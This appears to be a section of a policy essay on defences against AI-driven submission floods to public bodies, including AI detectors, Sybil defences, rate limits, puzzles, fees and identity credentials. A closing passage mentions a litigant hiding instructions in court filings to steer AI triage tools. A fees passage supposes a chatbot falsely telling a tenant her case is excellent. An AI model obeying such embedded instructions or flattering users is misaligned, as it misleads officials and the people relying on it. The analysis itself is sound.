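Park and colleagues had 135,389 manuscripts from a professional editing service, each paired with its edited version. Some dated from after ChatGPT's release. On the texts from before it, editing lowered one detector's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Editing changed neither the author nor the content, so these detectors were partly measuring how polished the prose was. One of the study's three authors works for the editing company, and the study did not include the commercial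 detectors that did well in the other tests.

A public body that buys a good commercial detector can therefore expect few errors on long texts by fluent writers, but one that downloads a free detector may accuse nearly everyone. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what share of human writers it is willing to accuse falsely, such as 0.5%, and then set the detector's threshold to stay below that limit. This is good practice, but it can't solve the problem in the invented consultation, because nearly all of the honest people flagged there had used AI.

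### Human readers

Staff without a detector form their own suspicions. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. When the officers thought an essay was more likely AI than human, GPTZero agreed 68% of the time. That is better than chance, but the figure also depends on the share of essays that were AI-written. If only one essay in 20 had been, equally skilled officers would have been wrong about roughly nine in ten of the essays they suspected.

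The officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected AI had written. The difference remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the essay and for whether AI had actually written it. An applicant who wrote her own essay in a style that sounded like AI could therefore lose marks without being accused of anything. The experiment was small, and one of the five officers gave almost every essay the same rating for AI likelihood. But the effect is worrying, because an applicant can't appeal against an unspoken suspicion as she could against a formal accusation.

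### People who need help to write

Disabled people can be wrongly flagged because their own writing resembles AI output or because they use AI when writing is hard for them.

The evidence on the first is thin. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, about one extra flag for every 200 posts. The detector dates from 2019, and they couldn't be sure who was autistic or whether AI had written some of the newer posts. They found no simple explanation for the difference, since the posts from autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable than the others.

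Even a rare error can be serious for the person accused. A professor at Adelphi University in New York accused Orion Newby, a first-year student, of using AI to write a paper. According to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, Newby is on the autism spectrum. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that he had written the paper with help from the school's tutors. A second alleged offence could have meant expulsion. His parents hired a lawyer, and in January 2026 a judge ordered the university to clear his record. According to LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, the judge found the decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason", particularly because Newby had submitted contrary AI detection results that the university had not meaningfully addressed.

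Few people could take a town council to court over an ignored comment. An accusation of this kind is also hard to disprove. As Chambers and Kelley point out, a plagiarism checker can show the passage that a student copied, but an AI detector gives only a verdict and a probability, which neither the official nor the accused can check.

More accurate detectors will reduce such mistakes, but they won't protect people who do use AI because writing is hard for them. If a woman with dyslexia dictates her complaint and has a chatbot tidy it up, a good detector will probably detect the AI use. GPTZero's "AI written" category explicitly includes human text that AI has rewritten, according to Isley and colleagues. Jabarian and Imas note that it may be hard to distinguish permitted help, such as grammar correction, from other uses of AI. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites research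 showing that detectors perform poorly when passages are short, when a person and an AI take turns writing, or when a person edits the AI's sentences. Many comments to public bodies probably fit at least one of these descriptions.

Some organisations now teach people to use AI for these purposes. Arundel (2026), in *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*, reports that an American technical assistance centre has published a guide for parents who use AI in disagreements with schools over special education. The guide covers good practice and cautions. A school district that treated AI-written letters as a sign of bad faith would penalise parents for following this advice. There seems to be no good measurement of how many disabled people rely on AI to write to public bodies, which is one more reason not to assume the number is small.

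### Judging people by their connections

An institution could judge a submission by the account that sent it instead of by its text. New accounts are suspicious because an attacker who needs 1,000 identities has to create them. But a consultation on a new road will also attract people who have never written to the council before, and their accounts will be new too.

Computer scientists have tried a more sophisticated version of this idea on social networks. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts but can't easily persuade many real people to befriend them, so fake accounts should have many links to each other and few to real accounts. The defence ranks accounts by how well their links connect them to a trusted account, and treats those below some cut-off as fake.

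Viswanath, Post and colleagues compared four such systems in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010) and found that, in essence, they all identified the close-knit community around the trusted account and ranked its members above everyone else. This works if all the honest people belong to one community, but if they belong to several with few links between them, those outside the trusted account's community look like fakes.

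To measure the effect, Viswanath and colleagues built an artificial network of 512 honest accounts and attached 256 fake ones to it with 40 links. They rearranged the links between honest accounts step by step, until those accounts formed two communities of 256 joined by only five links. Each account kept the same number of links throughout. All four systems were accurate at first, but by the end they did little better than chance.

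The fake accounts' 40 links went to random honest accounts, so about 20 would have led into the trusted account's own community. The honest people in the other community had only five links to that community, so by the systems' own measure they were less trustworthy than the fakes.

Viswanath and colleagues found the same pattern when they attached fake accounts to eight real networks, including students on Facebook and physicists who had co-written papers. The more sharply a network divided into communities, the worse the systems performed, with a correlation of −0.81. Attackers who know how such a system works can also aim their few links at people close to the trusted account.

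These experiments are old, and later systems also consider how accounts behave. Public bodies don't usually map their commenters' friendships, but an official does something similar when she trusts a letter because it comes from a group she knows or because a familiar organisation vouches for the sender. Recent immigrants, people in a remote village and tenants without an association may have strong ties to each other and almost none to anyone officials already know. If 200 of them write in the same week from new email accounts, they will look a lot like 200 fake people.

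### The cost of missing an attack

An agency that never investigated anyone would make no false accusations, but it would miss attacks that also silence people. When someone forges a letter from a resident, she loses control over what is said in her name, and the letter may say the opposite of what she thinks. If 150 tenants object to the demolition of their building and a developer sends letters from 200 invented tenants who support it, officials who believe the letters will conclude that the objectors are in the minority.

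The base rate can also be much higher than 2%. Axelsson thought that an organisation would have a serious problem if about 30% of activity were intrusive. Public comment has already passed that level. About 80% of the comments in the FCC's net neutrality proceeding were fake, and more than half of the comments in the Idaho consultation came from Max Weiss's program.

A poor test looks much better when the base rate of attacks is 80%. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 submissions in the invented consultation were attacks and 40% of the honest people still used AI. About 91% of the same detector's flags would then be correct, but it would still flag about 770 of the 2,000 honest people. Someone who writes with a chatbot has a 95% chance of being flagged at any base rate, so a high share of correct flags doesn't make the test any fairer to her.

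Whether a false accusation is worth the risk depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the original version, with 200 attacks, an agency that rejected every flagged submission would throw out about 20 honest ones for each fake. This would make sense only if accepting a fake did about 20 times as much harm as rejecting an honest person. That might be true of an election, but it is hard to believe of a consultation in which officials are supposed to weigh reasons. A fake letter with a bad argument does little damage there, and an honest letter may contain a fact nobody else knows.

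Wrongly flagging an honest person does less harm if a flag leads only to a closer look. If an agency asked all 3,973 flagged senders to confirm their letters, each honest sender would spend a minute or two replying. But the agency couldn't treat silence as a sign of guilt, since 167 of the 172 people the Southern California air district contacted never replied.

AI detectors are also weak against determined attackers. Epoch AI found that the three commercial products missed at most 1% of AI text written from a simple prompt. When the AI imitated a particular author's style from five samples, they missed 10% to 18%, and 24% to 29% for scientific writing. A resident who asks a chatbot for a polite letter has no reason to disguise the result, but a firm that invents residents does. Detectors will therefore tend to catch honest AI users more reliably than attackers.

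### Five separate questions

A better threat model for the invented consultation would start with the harms instead of the technology. The word "attack" combines at least five questions, each with its own evidence and consequences.

| Question | What could answer it | What the answer permits |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sender a real person? | Confirmation from an authority that can verify identities | If not, leave the submission out of any count of people |
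| Did the person named on it agree? | That person's reply, or a reliable record of her consent | If she did not, remove her name and don't count her |
| Is it one voice or many? | Evidence of who decided to send each submission | Count one actor once, however many names it uses, and count people who chose the same letter separately |
| Does it give new reasons? | Reading it, or grouping submissions by argument | If not, deal with it together with others that make the same point |
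| Does the sender intend to obstruct? | A plan, a statement or a pattern of conduct that has no better explanation | If so, restrict that sender, after notice and a chance to respond |

Whether AI wrote the text isn't among the questions, because none of the answers depends on it.

In the invented consultation, the firm's 200 letters carry the names of real people, so the agency wouldn't detect the fraud by checking that those people exist. It can detect it by asking whether they consented. Once the agency has evidence that the residents didn't agree, it can remove their names, count the letters as the work of one firm, and refer the firm for investigation. If one of the letters correctly points out that a traffic survey is out of date, officials should still check the survey.

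The 3,920 honest people who used AI are real people who each decided to write and approved their letters. They therefore count as 3,920 people in any measure of support, even if officials answer their shared arguments only once.

Real cases are also mixed. The 46 people behind nearly 4,000 comments on Japan's energy plan were apparently real and willing, so the only problem is whether the comments represent one voice or many. The same is true of the resident in the English Midlands who sent more than 500 objections to a housing scheme. A planning office could deal with the objections together and look for new points. It would need much more evidence to conclude that the resident meant to obstruct the office rather than just stop the houses.

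Checking whether messages come from one person or many can take a lot of work if it must be done for every sender, but an institution may not need to do it. In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues distinguish systems that try to detect false identities from systems that tolerate them but limit what anyone can gain from having many. Officials who consider each argument once, however many letters repeat it, are using the second approach. This keeps false identities from distorting how officials judge the arguments, but they can still inflate a count of supporters.

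An office may answer all five questions, find no attack and still have more submissions than it can read. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) proposes limiting the load without judging submissions' content or use of AI, partly because nobody can verify disclosures of AI use at scale. An institution would score each submission by features it can count, such as pages, claims and citations, and cap the total that enters review at one time. Submissions beyond the cap might have to wait, on the principle that a right to submit isn't a right to immediate processing.

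The proposal is theoretical, and Naito acknowledges that it could delay urgent cases and burden some people more than others. A person who needs a chatbot's help to explain a complicated medical history may produce a long document and wait longer as a result. But the office would tell her that it is busy, without suggesting that she attacked it.

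## Security defences applied to the public

Institutions now use versions of most of the defences that engineers built against overload and false identities. A defence that does little harm on a network can do much more when an institution applies it to the public, because a person who is turned away may give up, while a program can try again a minute later.

### Rate limits

A server with a rate limit counts the requests from each address or account over some period and refuses any above a fixed number. It doesn't need to judge whether the sender is hostile. The preprint server arXiv applies such limits to the interface that other software uses to download its records. In *Rate limit issue*, Maltzan (2026) told users that the interface had been slow for several days, traffic had risen, and staff had added limits on the new traffic.

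Rate limits can block people they aren't meant to stop. In *Rate exceeded?* (Idrissi, 2025), a user who normally fetched two or three records a day reported that arXiv had refused his request on the grounds that he had exceeded its rate limit. The cause is unclear, but the refusal probably inconvenienced him very little.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv applied a rate limit to researchers, allowing each person to submit at most two papers per calendar month. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), the rule covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but a paper counts only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. Since 2024, arXiv has also limited each person to three submissions in progress at once.

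arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, and that volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

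In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks. The cap therefore rations moderators' time without trying to detect AI. An author can submit two papers a month written with a chatbot, but has to hold back a third even if they wrote all three by hand.

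In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is weak evidence, since submissions vary with the academic calendar and might have risen even faster without the cap. The total also doesn't show whether ordinary authors now wait less, which was part of the cap's purpose.

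Co-authors can get around a cap of this kind by taking turns submitting. Ten of them can submit 20 papers a month, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this. Dishonest groups can do it too. In 2019, Max Weiss got around a limit on each internet address by switching to other addresses. A limit on each person similarly works only as well as the check on who counts as a person.

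Avasthi (2026), in a blog post she drafted with the help of Anthropic's Claude, objects that the cap burdens the wrong people. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work, and a student may want to post several thesis chapters. Because rejected papers count toward the cap, an author who is unsure whether a paper will pass has a reason not to submit it. She also points out that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv could restrict only them. Submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, much faster than total submissions, but the cap applies to every field.

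Her objection about targeting is strong, but moderators would have to read enough of someone's papers to judge them bad, which would take up the time arXiv is trying to save. arXiv had already left rate limits to moderators' discretion and found that this wasn't enough. Avasthi would instead let papers through quickly if they link their claims to data, code and a record of how the work was done, with software checking whether the results can be reproduced. This could work well for a statistical study but would do less for a philosopher or a pure mathematician, who may have nothing to attach except the argument.

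Platforms that collect reports of security flaws limit submissions in other ways. According to Rao's *Why can't I submit more findings*, Cantina raises a user's limit as the user builds a reputation, and its support staff can't make exceptions. This protects reviewers from throwaway accounts but restricts newcomers most. Intigriti limits how many reports a user can have open at once, and the user can send another when staff close one. This matches submissions to the reviewers' pace, but a slow office can silence someone by leaving her reports unanswered.

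Schmitz and colleagues note that none of these limits helps much with longer or more complicated submissions. A rate limit would have affected Donald Sauve's 50 extra court filings, but not a single 160-page objection to a housing scheme.

### Puzzles for the sender's computer

Another approach lets people send as many messages as they like but requires computing work for each one. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993) proposed that the sender's computer solve a puzzle before the recipient accepts an email. The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check. Solving a thousand puzzles must also take about a thousand times as much work as solving one, so that spammers can't save work by solving them in bulk.

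One of their puzzles uses square roots in modular arithmetic. In a small example, the task is to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. One answer is 6, because 6² is 36, which is 23 + 13. If the divisor is a prime number with 400 digits, finding an answer takes a computer more than a thousand multiplications, but checking one takes a single multiplication.

Proof-of-work was attractive because an honest person's computer is idle most of the time, so the extra computation would hardly inconvenience her. Charging real money would have been expensive. In slides for their talk on *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, Laurie and Clayton calculated that one cent per email would come to $91 billion a year, which implies about 9 trillion emails.

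It is hard to choose how long a computer should have to work on a puzzle before it can send an email. Suppose a spammer pays $1 a day to run a computer and makes $50 from each sale. If one recipient in a million buys, each email earns 0.005 cents, and a puzzle that takes a little over four seconds wipes out the profit. If one in 10,000 buys, the puzzle has to take about seven minutes. One computer could then send only 200 emails a day, so the secretary of a club with 1,000 members would need five days to send one newsletter. A spammer who has hijacked 10,000 computers, and doesn't pay for any of them, could still send 2 million emails a day.

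Those figures are only an illustration, but Laurie and Clayton (2004) did the same kind of calculation with the best data they could get. They calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard if spammers stole other people's computing time. The two answers were similar, and they concluded that a puzzle hard enough to deter spammers would also stop many legitimate senders.

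Some people tried to rescue proof of work by requiring it for only some messages. Adam Back suggested requiring a puzzle only for the first message to a stranger. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), accepting that this might change the calculation but saying he thought it brought many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that a spam filter flagged. If a public body used Back's version, people who had never written to it before would have to solve a puzzle. If it used Gardner-Stephen's, everyone whose messages were wrongly flagged would have to do the work.

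A puzzle would also cost far too little to stop a political campaign. At seven minutes each, 20,000 letters would take about 100 days of computer time, or $100 in the example above. That is half a cent per letter, while the broadband industry's campaign paid about 50 cents for each fake comment it sent to the FCC. Tiny costs can deter spammers because each message earns so little, but they will hardly matter to a company that may lose millions of dollars to a new regulation.

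### Fees

An institution that wants to impose a burden large enough to matter usually has to charge money. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the Australian government considered bringing back freedom-of-information fees, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. Opposition politicians called the changes undemocratic. Schmitz and colleagues list the Australian fees among responses that "appear effective", but elsewhere describe them as only under consideration, and they did not measure whether any response worked.

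In the earlier example of 1,000 tenants, a chatbot cut the trouble of complaining from the equivalent of £80 to £10, and complaints rose from 200 to 900. A £70 fee would bring the number back to 200 if everyone could pay. If half of the tenants couldn't spare £70 however bad their landlord was, the office would get 100 complaints, all from the better-off half. The old £80 of trouble was unfair too, but it kept out people who struggled to write rather than people with little money.

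Firms would often pay the fee. A claims company that keeps 30% of a £500 award earns £150 from each successful claim, so with a £70 fee per claim it still profits as long as it wins about half of its cases.

An institution could refund the £70 fee when a complaint succeeds. A tenant with a 90% chance of winning would expect to lose £7, and one with a 10% chance £63, so the fee would discourage weak claims much more than strong ones. But tenants would still need the £70 upfront, and many people can't judge their own chances, particularly if a chatbot has told them their case is excellent.

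A narrower measure is to change what intermediaries earn. Schmitz and colleagues report that the Netherlands, which had a surge in objections to property valuations, stopped companies from collecting fees on certain kinds of requests. Residents could still object for themselves. In many places, governments can't legally charge people who apply for welfare.

### Blocking and closing

A network operator who traces hostile traffic to a few internet addresses can quickly block them. But an address identifies a connection, not a person. A family shares one, and everyone in a library or a large office may too, so a block can cut off all of them while the attacker can move to a new address.

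Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese authorities blocked submissions by internet address and dismissed some responses in batches during the consultation on the energy plan, in which 46 people had sent nearly 4,000 comments. Blocking an address would stop someone from posting hundreds of comments from home, but it could also stop neighbours in the same building from commenting once, and they could not easily prove that they were different people. The problem was apparently that a few people had each sent many comments, so instead of blocking anyone, officials could have accepted all the comments and counted how many people sent them.

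The most complete defence is to stop accepting submissions from the public, and open-source projects have done this to varying degrees. According to Afroz and colleagues, some now accept contributions by invitation only, some reject all unsolicited pull requests, and some no longer take outside reports of security flaws. Other projects still accept public submissions but restrict them. The Ghostty project, which makes a program for typing commands to a computer, requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand the code they send. The Linux kernel's developers moved duplicate AI-generated reports off their private security mailing list.

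arXiv closed one channel in late 2025, when its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. As The Decoder notes, these had never officially been an accepted type of paper, and moderators had let them in at their discretion. The change saved moderators' time by relying on the reviewers of journals and conferences, who have too much to read as well.

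Afroz and colleagues asked developers which defences they would likely adopt. Stricter automated tests had the most support, at 73%, and 71% would close submissions that showed obvious warning signs, such as a drastic rewrite nobody had approved. Both take little effort. Only 34% favoured spreading the work of sorting submissions among more people, which would turn nobody away but needs volunteers most projects don't have.

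### Worse contributions or stricter reviewers?

In the open-source study, the acceptance rate for one-time contributors fell by 18%, which may partly reflect these defences. AI may have made the contributions worse, but stricter reviewing would also lower the rate, and Afroz and colleagues did not measure how strictly each project reviewed contributions.

Extra bad contributions can explain only part of the fall in the acceptance rate. One-time contributors sent 5.8% more pull requests than expected. If all the extra ones were worthless and projects treated the rest as before, the rate would have dropped from 50% to about 47%, a relative fall of 5.5% and less than a third of the actual one. Projects accepted about 13% fewer of these pull requests in absolute numbers than the forecast implied, so something must have changed for contributions that would have arrived anyway. Either the same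 contributors now used AI and did worse work, or careless newcomers replaced careful ones, or reviewers accepted less.

The timing gives some support to lower quality as an explanation. Several of the best-known restrictions, such as curl's decision to stop paying for reports, came in 2026, after the study's data ended. Formal barriers also tend to discourage submissions, whereas the number of pull requests rose. But developers were already discussing closures by the spring of 2025, and a tired reviewer can become stricter without announcing a policy. Mentors also complained that people were "gobbling up" the easiest tasks. If two newcomers fix the same bug, the project can accept only one fix, even if both are good.

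Lower quality probably explains more of the fall than formal barriers do, but the study can't show how much. In a better test, experienced reviewers would judge a mixture of pull requests from 2023 and 2025 with the dates removed. If they accepted both groups at the same rate, that would suggest the contributions had not become worse. Researchers could also compare projects that changed their rules with similar ones that didn't.

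Rejection figures can be a misleading justification for a defence, because the defence itself can raise them. If a regulator starts discarding letters that look AI-written, it will reject a larger share of letters, and officials could easily take the increase as proof that the public is sending more rubbish.

### Identity checks and proof of personhood

Douceur argued that a large system can't keep out false identities without some trusted authority. A public body can rely on such an authority by asking people to log in with an official digital identity. Schmitz and colleagues recommend this for the most exposed services, because it would let an agency limit how much each person sends and make organised flooding harder. More than 100 jurisdictions have some digital identity infrastructure, though its quality varies widely. Estonia, Denmark, Singapore and South Korea have mandatory systems.

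An ordinary login tells the agency exactly who is writing. Proof of personhood aims to show only that an account belongs to one real, distinct person. Adler and colleagues described a version called personhood credentials in 2024, and it could work in a consultation roughly as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks a resident once and makes sure that she has no credential already.
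2. Her phone creates a long secret number. The issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a list of valid credentials.
3. When she comments, her phone combines the secret with the name of the consultation to produce a code. It also produces a mathematical proof that the secret belongs to someone on the list, without showing which person.
4. The agency checks the proof and stores the code with her letter.

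If she writes again to the same consultation, her phone produces the same code, so officials can see that both letters come from one person. Her phone produces a different code for another consultation, so nobody can connect her letters across the two consultations.

The best-known system in use, World ID, issues credentials after a device scans a person's irises. People don't need a passport to enrol, but they must trust a private company's equipment with their iris scans, and authorities in Spain and Kenya have at times ordered the company to stop collecting data.

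Such a credential would have stopped most of the false comments to the FCC, since neither the 19-year-old nor the marketing firms could have produced millions of distinct codes. It would also have shown Japanese officials how few people were behind the repeated comments on the energy plan. But it shows only that somebody with a valid credential approved a message, not who wrote the text, whether the sender believes it, or whether someone paid her to send it. A resident can ask a chatbot for a letter and sign it with a genuine credential, or let an AI agent do both. The federal litigants and the people who send reports to curl are mostly real people writing for themselves, so identity checks would hardly reduce those workloads.

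People can also sell or lend their credentials. A campaign that needs 10,000 names could pay 10,000 people £5 each to approve a letter. Having to pay them makes false support more expensive, which is useful, but the letters would still pass every check.

A factory worker who wants to report her employer's pollution may not write at all if she has to log in under her own name. The scheme above keeps her anonymous to the agency and the public, but she has to believe that it does, and few people can check the mathematics. The contents of her letter could still identify her if only three people know what she knows.

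Some people will not have the documents or phone the check requires. Suppose 5% of the 9,800 honest people in the earlier hypothetical consultation couldn't pass the check or didn't want to try. The agency would lose 490 of them to block 200 fake letters. It could reduce that loss by letting people without a credential comment but leaving them out of any count of supporters, since an argument is worth reading whoever sends it. The check is easier to justify for a tally like Washington State's, where the sign-ins contribute only a number.

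Communities sometimes rely on personal endorsement instead. Gault reports that since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. New authors outside the usual universities may not know anyone who could endorse them. In Afroz and colleagues' survey, only 39% of developers said they would be likely to base trust on verified identity or endorsement.

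### More capacity

An operator facing a flash crowd adds servers, and a public office can similarly hire more people. In the queue described earlier, an office that can clear 100 cases a day and receives 99 has an average delay of one day. If it raises its capacity by 5%, the delay falls to a sixth of a day. Applicants don't have to prove or pay anything. But staff cost money and take time to train, and a faster office may attract more cases.

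Structured forms take less work to process than free text, which most of the services that Schmitz and colleagues studied accept, often at any length. A form can ask where and when a street flooded, and allow 100 words for anything else, so that officials can compare answers quickly. But it may leave no room for a point its designer didn't foresee. A traffic survey, for example, might not ask about the school run. Forms also make AI use harder to notice, because a chatbot's short answer looks like anyone else's, although this matters little to an office that only needs to know about the flood.

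AI triage, in which software sorts submissions before a person looks at them, saves the most time. Typically a tool groups letters by topic, combines those that make the same argument and writes a summary for officials. The trial by Britain's housing ministry suggests this can cut days of work to minutes. But officials may then read only the summary, in which case no person would read the letter that a resident spent an evening writing to explain her situation.

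When a tool summarises letters from the public, the summary is most likely to lose a point that only one person made, which may be the most valuable one. Checking a sample of letters won't reliably reveal this. Suppose the tool handles 10,000 letters and leaves out important points from five of them. An official who reads 100 letters at random has about a 5% chance of finding at least one of the five. To have a 95% chance, she would have to read about 4,500. Staff could do better by reading every letter that the tool could not group with others, but they would still miss an unusual letter that the tool had wrongly grouped with letters making a common argument.

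Triage also gives people a reason to write for the machine. The Connecticut plaintiff who hid instructions in court filings did this crudely, and others may learn which phrases get a letter prioritised. Developers are wary too. Fewer than half of those surveyed (48%) would use AI reviewers as a first filter, and one maintainer told Afroz and colleagues that language models are "very poor at detecting other LLMs".

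### How governments have responded

Governments had responded explicitly to 56% of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction such as fees or access limits in 14, and redesigned the service in 13. Capacity measures are therefore more common than barriers in this collection, which is encouraging, but the categories are broad. The AI tools include software that helps British planners analyse comments, which adds reading capacity, and software that looks for fake medical certificates in Brazil, which is a filter. The redesigns were all small, such as a South Korean service that lets people check whether a case number is real.

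Schmitz and colleagues think it plausible, though not certain, that friction will again become the default response to a surge. An agency can introduce a fee or a block within days, while a new identity system or a redesigned service can take years and may need legislation. They recommend that governments identify their most exposed services and settle which defences would be legal in advance. This seems right, but governments should also work out beforehand which problem each service has, because a defence against one problem may do nothing about another.

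| Defence | Problem it addresses | What gets past it | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | A few senders take up most of the reviewers' time | Groups that take turns, and very long submissions | Productive honest senders |
| Computational puzzle | Bulk messages that each earn almost nothing | Campaigns with money, and hijacked computers | Honest people who write to many recipients |
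| Fee | Requests worth little to the sender | Firms that profit from each claim | People with little money |
| Blocking addresses | Many submissions from a few connections | Anyone who changes address | People who share a connection |
| Closing the channel | Overload of any kind | Very little, but useful submissions stop too | Newcomers |
| Proof of personhood | One actor under many names | Real people who send poor, paid-for or AI-written text | People without documents, and those afraid to identify themselves |
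| Structured forms | Long or disorganised text | Large numbers of short, plausible answers | People with unusual cases |
| AI triage | Slow sorting and summarising | Text written to influence the tool | People whose point nobody else made |
| More staff | Too many genuine submissions | False names and false claims | Taxpayers |
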